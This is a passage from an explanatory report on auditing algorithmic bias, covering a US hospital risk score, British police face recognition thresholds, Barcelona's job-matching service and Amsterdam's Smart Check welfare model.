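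To measure how many places Black patients were missing out on, the researchers simulated a programme with no gap in health between Black and White patients at the threshold. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the Black share of patients above it rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's headline figure, but it is not a forecast of what a better score would achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the score was meant to predict, which no software could know in advance. It also only replaced White patients with Black patients, never the reverse.

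### Changing what the model predicts

A more realistic estimate comes from three new models that Obermeyer and colleagues trained on two-thirds of the hospital's sample and tested on the rest. The models used the same inputs, again without race, and differed only in what they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

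| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The paper describes the models' performance as otherwise similar, which is a little generous. The patients chosen by the model trained on illness accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those chosen by the model trained on cost, a difference that would matter to a hospital trying to control spending. But care management mostly works by preventing emergencies, so avoidable costs are the more relevant measure of savings. On that measure, the model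 trained on illness did almost as well.

None of the three targets measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme. Health systems assume that patients with the greatest needs benefit most, but the study does not test this assumption.

Doctors had the final say on many enrolments but did little to correct the bias, even though they could see extra information from each patient's records. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Enrolling patients at random from among those with similar scores would have made the share 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from among those with similar scores would have raised it to 26.9%. A hospital therefore cannot assume that human review will make up for a biased score.

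### How the vendor responded

The researchers contacted the vendor only after finishing their analysis. They took no money from it and signed no confidentiality agreement that limited what they could report. They could work this way because a hospital that used the score helped them obtain the data. In the pymetrics studies, by contrast, the vendor supplied the data and had a say in the terms. The hospital's records also suited the question better, because they showed how patients fared as well as how the software scored them.

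The vendor confirmed the result by repeating the analysis on its own national data, which covered 3,695,943 people with commercial insurance. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the vendor then retrained the model with the same inputs and training process, but had it predict an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost instead of cost alone. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

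That figure comes from an experiment on the vendor's data, not from a product in use. When the paper appeared, the researchers were still working with the vendor, without pay, on an improved version that both hoped to include in a future release. The paper therefore cannot show whether hospitals received a less biased score.

The medical records are confidential, so the researchers published their code with a synthetic dataset that imitates the real one. Other people can use these to check the method, but they would need real patients' records to confirm the finding.

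### Later work on finding a bad target

Other researchers have since used the case to develop audit methods. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) finds that when a model predicts a flawed proxy, an extra input can improve predictions of the proxy while making predictions of the real outcome worse. In health care, for example, a patient's distance from the nearest clinic might help a model predict spending because people who live far away get less treatment. An auditor who only checks whether each input improves the spending predictions would want to keep it.

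Auditors may also have far fewer records than Obermeyer and colleagues did. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (2025) tests a method called AEquity, which compares how readily a model can learn from each group's data. The researchers took a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, and compared the same three possible targets: total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. They report that AEquity can identify the least biased target even from a sample this small. This is promising, but they already knew the bias was there. The method also works only if someone has recorded a better target to compare with cost.

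Auditors can also use simulation when real records are hard to get, as *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (2026) does for clinical AI. A simulation can show whether an audit method would catch a type of bias that the simulation's designers have thought of. It could not have revealed that real hospitals were spending less on Black patients, because the designers would have had to put that fact into the simulation.

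Paired tests of medical triage, such as Vohra and Ravikiran's, could not have revealed it either, because they do not compare a model's urgency ratings with how sick real patients are.

### US rules on clinical decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health-care law, prohibits discrimination by race, sex, age, disability and other traits in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers everything from paper flowcharts to software for screening and risk assessment, according to the law firm Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, so it appears to include a score that selects patients for care management. The rule binds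 deployers such as hospitals and insurers. In January 2025 the department's civil rights office reminded them to take "reasonable steps" to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination when they use AI, according to ADA News' *How can providers minimize discrimination in AI?*.

The rule would have helped only a little in this case. It requires deployers to look for tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. The risk score used age and sex, so a hospital would have had reason to review it, but the list of inputs gave no sign of a racial disparity. The rule does not require an outside audit or a comparison of scores with patients' health. In *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms*, the National Health Law Program welcomed the rule but warned that much depends on what counts as reasonable effort, and that many tools used in health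 care fall outside the rule's definition.

The provision on decision tools was still in force in 2026. A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, but only where they extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) does not list the provision on decision tools among those parts, and it confirms that the rest of the rule stands.

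In July 2026, HHS ended liability for disparate impact under its regulations for Title VI, the main US law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. It now treats statistical disparities only as possible evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, notes that the change is limited to Title VI. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, and the department's announcement did not mention decision tools. It is therefore unclear whether a hospital would now be liable for using a score like this one, which disadvantaged Black patients, apparently unintentionally.

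Hospitals are also about to lose a source of information about the tools they buy. Since January 2025, vendors of federally certified health record software have had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool they offer. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says these include the tool's intended use, the data it learned from and how the developer validated it. The federal office for health information technology (ONC) removes this requirement in its rule *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), as part of a wider deregulation that takes effect between late December 2026 and 1 January 2027. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports that the whole package is expected to save $1.55 billion.

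Such disclosures cannot measure bias, but they could have given hospitals a reason to compare the risk scores with their own medical records. A hospital could have read that the tool was meant to find patients with complex needs but that its developer had validated it on cost.

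## Government testing of police face recognition in Britain

British police use face recognition software to compare pictures of suspects with millions of photographs of people they have arrested. A government laboratory found that the software could make almost no false matches when it required two faces to be very similar, but that with a lower similarity threshold, false matches could be spread very unevenly across ethnic groups. Police raised the threshold in 2024 to reduce the bias, then reversed the change a month later because they were getting fewer leads.

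### From *Gender Shades* to government tests

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the best-known audit of face analysis, *Gender Shades*, in 2018. They ran photographs of politicians through commercial products that guess a person's sex, and calculated error rates separately for darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women and men. The products made by far the most mistakes on darker-skinned women, which overall accuracy figures had hidden. In a 2019 follow-up, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies named in the first study had released better versions, with the largest gains for darker-skinned women. Products from two companies not named in the first study did worse on that group. This suggests that public naming puts pressure on vendors, but Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for those two companies, so they could not compare rates of improvement.

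Guessing a person's sex is a different task from identifying them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests software that identifies people. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* credits *Gender Shades* with prompting NIST to assess differences between groups from late 2019. NIST's first study found high error rates for Asian, African American, Native American and Pacific Islander faces in "one-to-one" searches, according to Axios' *Law enforcement's rising problem* (2019). In 2021 NIST reported that the more accurate products made so few errors that differences by sex and race were insignificant. Yet CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) cites a finding that the top system of March 2025 still falsely matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men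 aged 35 to 50. A ratio can be that large even when both error rates are tiny.

### The test of the national police database

The main British test is the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the government published that December. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested version 5.5 of the Cognitec software that police use to search the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the results, the database holds about 19 million custody photographs and police search it about 25,000 times a month. An officer submits a "probe" image, perhaps from CCTV or a phone, and the software returns the most similar faces. A trained operator examines them and passes any apparent match to an investigator.

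The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, provides this system to the police and commissioned the test. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the policing minister, Sarah Jones (2025), said the Home Office wanted forces to be able to assure themselves that they were meeting the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect different groups. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) acknowledges that in 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had not fully complied with equality law in two trials of live face recognition.

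The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, whom the Metropolitan Police had recruited from police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. The volunteers included 98 Asian, 111 Black and 168 White people, aged between 12 and 76. The photographs ranged from custody-style portraits to selfies. The laboratory searched for these people in a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with about 30,000 for each sex in each of those three ethnic groups.

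It set the software two tasks:

- In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the volunteer, and the laboratory checked whether the software found it. The share of successes is the true positive rate.
- In 3,914 searches, the database contained no photograph of the volunteer, so any face the software returned was wrong. The share of searches that returned at least one wrong face is the false positive rate.

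The software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches when the laboratory set it to return its best matches, however weak. Accuracy was almost identical for every group. This result does not measure how the software performs when the person searched for is not in the database, though a vendor could truthfully quote it as evidence of fairness.

### How the disparity depends on the threshold

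The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and police can set it to return only faces that score above a threshold. A higher threshold removes more incorrect matches, but also some correct ones. The table shows the results at each threshold the laboratory reported.

| | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True positive rate, everyone** | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
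| **False positive rate, everyone** | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

At a match threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches. At 0.70, it returned a wrong face in 72% of searches for Black women and 8% of searches for White men. At 0.80, the false positive rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

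An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose police search for ten people from group A and ten from group B, none of whom is in the database. The most similar wrong face in each search gets these scores:

- Group A: 0.55, 0.58, 0.61, 0.62, 0.63, 0.65, 0.66, 0.68, 0.71, 0.74
- Group B: 0.64, 0.67, 0.69, 0.71, 0.73, 0.76, 0.78, 0.81, 0.83, 0.86

Group B's scores are about 0.1 higher on average, and the number of false matches depends on the threshold:

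| Threshold | False matches, group A | False matches, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.80 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 0.70 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 0.50 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The software and the difference in scores are the same at every threshold, but an auditor who tested only at 0.90 or 0.50 would find no disparity.

The choice between a ratio and a difference also affects how bad each setting looks. The most quoted finding, that false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for White women, comes from the results at 0.80. The White women's rate there was 0.1%, which probably represents a single search, so one more error would have roughly halved the ratio. At 0.70 the ratio is only about 5, but the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 57, and far more Black women would be falsely matched.

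At the 0.85 setting, the laboratory judged the differences in false positives too small to be statistically significant, but this is weak evidence of fairness. If each volunteer featured in a similar number of searches, there were only eight or nine false positives at that setting, about seven of them from searches for Black women. The volunteers included only 60 Black women, so a few people with common-looking faces could account for all seven, and a larger test might or might not find a real disparity.

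Some differences between ethnic groups remained even at the 0.90 setting. The software found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91% of the White ones and 87% of the Black ones. Missed matches may benefit guilty suspects but not their victims.

An audit result therefore applies to a particular setting of a particular product. The laboratory's earlier *Equitability study* (2023) tested NEC's NeoFace, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. With live cameras, it found no statistically significant differences at a threshold of 0.60, but a significant imbalance at 0.58 and below, according to ID Tech. Essex Police then said that it would use a threshold of "0.6 or above" to treat groups equally. But Essex used software from another company, Corsight, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*.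 Different products score faces on different scales, so a threshold of 0.60 in one is not equivalent to 0.60 in another.

Essex Police later paused its use of live face recognition after finding potential bias. According to *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, the force told Liberty Investigates that it had worked with the supplier and revised its procedures, and that it was confident it could resume.

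### What officials knew, and when

The Home Office had signs of a problem well before the laboratory's test. In 2022, a year after Cognitec's algorithm was upgraded in the police system, Home Office tests found more false positives for women than for men and varying performance across racial groups. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, describes these results and internal documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates policy across forces.

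Jones (2026), in another answer titled *Police*, gave Parliament the official dates. The laboratory shared draft findings with the Home Office in March 2024, and ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it for publication in October 2025. The government published it on 4 December 2025.

Police leaders learned of the findings in September 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey. The NPCC ordered forces to use a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order the following month after forces complained. The public knew nothing of this. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported that the police inspectorate urged forces in 2025 to "fully exploit" the searches and recommended that they check images against the available databases before closing any investigation.

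The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias only about a week before publishing its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). It called this "disappointing", given its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The APCC (2025), which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, was blunter and attributed the absence of known harm more to luck than design.

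Letting a client decide when to publish can lead to long delays. The Home Office had the draft findings for about 20 months, whereas the pymetrics contract allowed the company only 30 days.

### The argument over the threshold

Police objected to the higher threshold because it cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. In its documents, the NPCC accepted that the change significantly reduced bias, but described a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". An officer can discard a wrong face on a list, but a missed match may leave a violent offender unidentified. The Home Office also points out that a trained operator and an investigator must both examine any match, and that police must seek other evidence before acting. According to the NPCC documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025.

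Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and that wrong matches waste police time. The absence of reported arrests is limited reassurance, since nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a false match.

The dispute depends partly on how many of the leads that police lost were correct. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 removed every false match and 8% of correct ones. If the same happened in real searches, most of the lost leads would have been wrong. But real images are often blurred or badly lit, which can lower the score of a correct match, so the higher threshold might also have removed many correct leads. Police could find out by rerunning old searches from cases in which they later confirmed the suspect's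 identity. Wilding and Boffey report no such test, and without one the fall from 56% to 14% does not show how much useful information police lost.

The Home Office and NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using. The Home Office's *Summary* states that at the operational setting, the software found the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software reached 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 and below, where the disparities were large. This suggests that police were using a threshold in that range, which seems inconsistent with the *Summary*'s description of the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

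### What the laboratory test left out

The volunteers' photographs were in focus and showed the whole face. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) point out in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* that most accuracy tests use better images than police do. Custody photographs can be poor too. A Scottish review found that a "sizeable portion" of custody photographs from 2019 to 2024 were unusable for face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*.

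The real database is about 100 times as large as the test database, so each search has many more chances of finding a lookalike. It also has a different mix of people. If it mirrored the arrest figures that the laboratory cites, it would hold about six times as many photographs of Black women as the test database and more than 400 times as many of White men. Most false matches come from the same group as the person in the probe image, so false positives could rise much more for White men than for Black women. The laboratory's rates are therefore not estimates of the error rates in real searches, and the real disparity could be smaller than the one it measured.

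**Whom police search for.** The people at risk from a false match are those with a photograph in the database, who may become suspects in a crime they had nothing to do with. Which of them the software returns depends partly on whom police are looking for. The laboratory estimated who would appear as the top false match at a threshold of 0.70 if police searched for each group in proportion to arrests:

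| | Share of searches | Share of top false matches |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 29% |

With equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women would have made up 37% of the false matches. The laboratory concluded that the choice of whom to search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. This is true of the total number of false matches, but Black women still appear among them about nine times as often as their share of searches would suggest. Police decisions about whom to check can add another disparity. In 2025, ethnic minority people made up 24% of the people South Wales Police officers selected for face checks, but about 7% of the population, according to a Guardian report summarised by the news site Bot Mutiny, which also published *UK Police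 Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

**What officers do with a match.** The laboratory explicitly excluded human review, which the police rely on to defend the lower threshold. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine these safeguards, and the inspectors reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny recounts their findings that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and that some did too little checking before acting. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action. Users also submitted blurred images and images with several faces. These findings undermine the claim that human review reliably makes up for biased software, though they do not establish how often it fails.

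An outsider can assess these practices without access to the algorithm. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022) offers a method for judging whether police use of face recognition in England and Wales is ethical and legal. Such an audit needs good records, but the inspectors found that police did not always log their searches, according to CaraComp.

### What changed in 2026

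The ICO audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The inspectors still found that the database software was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. CaraComp reports that they counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match.

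The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia, which the National Physical Laboratory also tested in its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). In December 2025 officials expected it to enter service in 2026. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), dated 4 November, the Home Office now promises that forces can adopt it from 2027. Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions of its product were more accurate and much less biased. Public criticism may lead a vendor to improve its product, but people in a police database benefit only if the police install the new version.

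The Home Office's description of the replacement has also become less careful. In 2025 it wrote that police could use the Idemia software "at settings with no significant demographic variation". By November 2026 it was calling the software itself "without bias", though the earlier claim covered only certain settings. Cognitec's software also had settings with no significant variation in false positives, but police found them too strict.

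The government plans to pass a law requiring independent tests of police technology for bias by age, sex and race, and to create a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using a system. In the November announcement, the Home Office did not commit to publishing the thresholds that police use. Unless it publishes them, outsiders will not be able to tell which of the laboratory's results apply to real searches.

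## Audits of a job service in Barcelona and a welfare check in Amsterdam

The laboratory that tested British police software did not test the officers who choose whom to search for and act on the matches. An audit of Barcelona's public job service, published in August 2026, covered both the staff and the software. It found that men and women got jobs through the service in almost equal numbers, but staff shortlisted women less often for better-paid and full-time work. In Amsterdam, the city removed a bias from a model for screening welfare applications, then found a different bias when it used the model on new applicants. A model that passes its tests before release can therefore still contribute to unequal outcomes, because of how people use it or because new applicants differ from those in the tests.

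### Seven stages from vacancy to employer

Analysts at Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, find candidates for employers' vacancies by searching TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so the same person can appear many times.

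The audit divides the process into seven stages and lists what the agency cannot see at each one:

| Stage | What happens | What the agency lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacancy | An employer sends a job description, requirements and pay | A set procedure for spotting requirements that exclude a group |
| 2. Assignment | One analyst takes charge of the vacancy | A way to compare analysts' decisions |
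| 3. Search terms | The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords | A record of the keywords |
| 4. Search | TalentClue finds and ranks profiles | The platform's matching rules, and a record of the filters used |
| 5. Results | The analyst sees the profiles that match | A record of who was left out |
| 6. Shortlist | The analyst reviews the profiles and picks some | Reasons for including or rejecting anyone |
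| 7. Employer | The employer interviews and decides | Systematic information about the outcome |

The filters include sex and age. An analyst could search only for men under 40, and the agency would have no record of the search.

### Equal totals and unequal shortlists

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. The difference was not statistically significant, and it corresponds to an impact ratio of about 0.93. The shortlisting rates were less even:

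| Group | Shortlisted | Men in the same category | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, jobs paying under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Women, jobs paying €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Women, jobs paying over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Women, part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Women, full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Women aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.78 |
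| Non-binary candidates, all jobs | 3.51% | 11.89% | 0.30 |

Women's share of candidates also fell within some sectors. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but 14.6% of those shortlisted. In health care, their share rose by 4.9 percentage points. Women's share did not change significantly in 15 of the 20 sectors.

Pooling different kinds of job hid some of these gaps, as it did in the pymetrics data. Another difference is that the equal totals count hires, while the table counts shortlistings. In 2017 the overall shortlisting rates for men and women differed by about 6.5 percentage points, so an auditor could have seen a problem that year without dividing the data by salary. The equal totals are also weak evidence because the agency does not systematically find out whom employers hire.

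Galdón-Clavell argues that the kind of compliance audit New York requires would have found the system non-discriminatory. That is doubtful, because New York's auditors calculate selection rates for a tool's own output, which here would be closer to the shortlist than to the final hire. The law also does not require them to judge whether a tool discriminates.

The gap in shortlisting shrank to less than 1.3 points by 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Halving both groups' rates would only have halved the gap, to about 3.3 points, so something else must have changed too, but the data don't show what. An auditor who looked only at 2017 would have reached quite different conclusions about the service from one who looked only at 2022.

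### How much weight the figures can bear

The comparisons between men and women use more than 240,000 records for each sex, while only 285 records are for candidates listed as non-binary or "other". Analysts shortlisted ten of those 285, or 3.51%. The gap was statistically significant, but the test assumes that each record is independent, and the 285 records may come from far fewer people. The audit also reports that the agency forwarded none of these candidates to an employer. However, it forwarded only about 0.5% of Spanish candidates, and at that rate the expected number out of 285 would be one or two.

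The audit found no candidates over 55, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's active labour force. Finding none over five years looks more like missing data than a service that turned every older person away. Galdón-Clavell accepts that someone may have removed these records when preparing the dataset. If so, nobody can use the dataset to check for discrimination against older candidates.

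Some of the published sample sizes are inconsistent. The paper reports that 24% of records lack the candidate's gender, which would leave about 378,000 that include it, but it also counts more than 240,000 records each for men and women. It reports shortlisting rates of 5.80% for candidates from other EU countries and 6.48% for those from outside the EU, compared with 10.27% for Spanish candidates. But it gives the size of the non-EU group as 242 and says that the agency forwarded 0.077% of them, which would be about a fifth of one candidate. The paper treats its findings on origin as only indicative, and they need checking before anyone relies on them.

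More seriously, the data contain no information about candidates' skills, work experience or detailed qualifications, so the auditor could not compare men and women who were equally suited to a job. The data do include education levels, which may partly explain the gap. Analysts shortlisted people in several categories of higher education 40% to 42% less often than high-school graduates, and women were over-represented in some of those categories. The agency may have passed over candidates who looked overqualified, which would put women at a disadvantage even if nobody considered their sex.

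The average minimum salary of vacancies matched to women was €1,147 lower than for men, and it was also lower in 15 of 20 sectors. Galdón-Clavell argues that preferences cannot explain the disparity in full-time work, because analysts, not candidates, decide the matches. Yet the paper's salary chart refers to the "role applied to", and the paper suggests that rising numbers of applications drove shortlisting rates down. If candidates applied for particular vacancies, women's own preferences could also account for some of the difference.

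### The candidates nobody counted

TalentClue's vendor did not give the agency or the auditor its matching rules, the weight it gives to each factor, or the results of any fairness tests of its own. This matters because the agency keeps no record of the people a search leaves out. In an invented example, 100 men and 100 women in the database are suitable for a job:

| | Men | Women | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
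|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable candidates | 100 | 100 | |
| Shown to the analyst | 80 | 40 | 0.50 |
| Shortlisted by the analyst | 8 | 4 | |
| Shortlisted, as a share of those shown | 10% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Shortlisted, as a share of those suitable | 8% | 4% | 0.50 |

An auditor who has records only of the candidates shown to the analyst would calculate an impact ratio of 1, because the analyst treated those candidates equally. But the search had already halved women's chances, and the auditor could not tell whether the platform's ranking or the analyst's keywords had caused this. The Barcelona audit showed that outcomes differed, but it could not separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts' judgment.

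Some of these problems would be easy to fix. The agency could record each analyst's filters and keywords without the vendor's help, and it could make access to documentation and test results a condition of its next contract. The audit recommends both, along with continuous monitoring, which the EU AI Act also requires of providers of high-risk systems.

Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, a firm that sells audits, and applied the firm's own method. Eticas therefore stands to gain from the recommendation that outside evaluators help with continuous monitoring, although there is a good reason for it, since the shortlisting gap changed between 2017 and 2022. An EU research programme funded the audit on the condition that it cover only bias and fairness, so it did not assess privacy or governance.

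### Amsterdam's plan for a fair welfare check

Amsterdam had far more control over its system than Barcelona had over its own, because Amsterdam's staff built theirs. The city also had strong reasons to be careful after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. An algorithm had helped select suspects, and the government resigned in 2021.

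Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project in detail, drawing on a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. A caseworker checked each welfare application for irregularities and could pass it to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker's first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much must repay the excess.

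The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. It learned from 3,400 past investigations which of these facts were associated with problems. According to Lighthouse Reports, it gave each application a risk score and flagged those above 0.56 as "investigation worthy". It did not use gender, nationality or age, though the 15 facts could act as proxies for them. City staff would check every flagged application and make the final decision.

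Several outside bodies reviewed the project while the city was building it. The consultancy Deloitte and the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission approved it, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others, did not. The council's comments persuaded the city to use fewer variables and drop age, but in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. A later notice about the project, Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), calls the council's input "valuable". That is a fair description of its effect on the design, but the city did not follow the council's main advice, which was to stop.

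### Choosing who bears the mistakes

City officials had to decide what equal treatment would mean. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
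| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants did worse on the last, because a flag against one of them was more likely to be a mistake. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data merited investigation. When base rates differ like this, an imperfect model cannot be fair on every measure.

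The city chose the second measure, which spreads needless investigations evenly across groups. This choice is reasonable but does not guarantee equal treatment for people who have done nothing wrong. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, it would have flagged about 35% of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

### The first model and its repair

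The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

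The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which deployers rarely do. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

The team tried to correct the bias by nationality through reweighting, which makes some past cases count more than others when the model is trained. Suppose the past investigations cover 100 people with a Western nationality, of whom 40 had a problem, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, of whom 60 did. In the non-Western group, the team could count each case with a problem as 50/60, or about 0.83, of a case and each case without one as 50/40, or 1.25. In the Western group, each case with a problem would count as 1.25 and each case without one as about 0.83. Each group would then have a weighted total of 50 cases with a problem and 50 without, so the model would be less likely to treat a trait common among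 non-Western applicants as a warning sign.

In the city's tests, reweighting removed most of the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western nationals. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But reweighting made the model less fair in ways that the city's chosen measure did not capture. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the share of flags that were wrong, shown in the last row of the table above, grew substantially. The model also became less fair to full-time parents, whom it had already flagged wrongly more often than other people. The city had not tested for bias against parents.

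Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, warned officials that even if reweighting made the model fair to migrants overall, it might still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postal codes. An auditor can test any one of these groups, but there are always smaller ones with fewer cases.

### New applicants, new bias

The city then used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports says this pilot ran from June to August, while the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register gives April to July. This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants too often. The model was supposed to send fewer people for investigation but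 sent more, and it was hardly any better than the old process at picking the right ones.

The cut-off score caused part of the problem. More than half of the past cases used to train the model had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A cut-off suited to the past cases would flag far too many ordinary applicants, and the city could have solved that by raising the cut-off. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and Lighthouse Reports does not settle on a cause. The correction may have been too strong for the new applicants. It changed how the model treated traits that were associated with nationality in the old records. If those traits were less closely linked to nationality or to real problems in 2023, the same correction could have reversed the bias.

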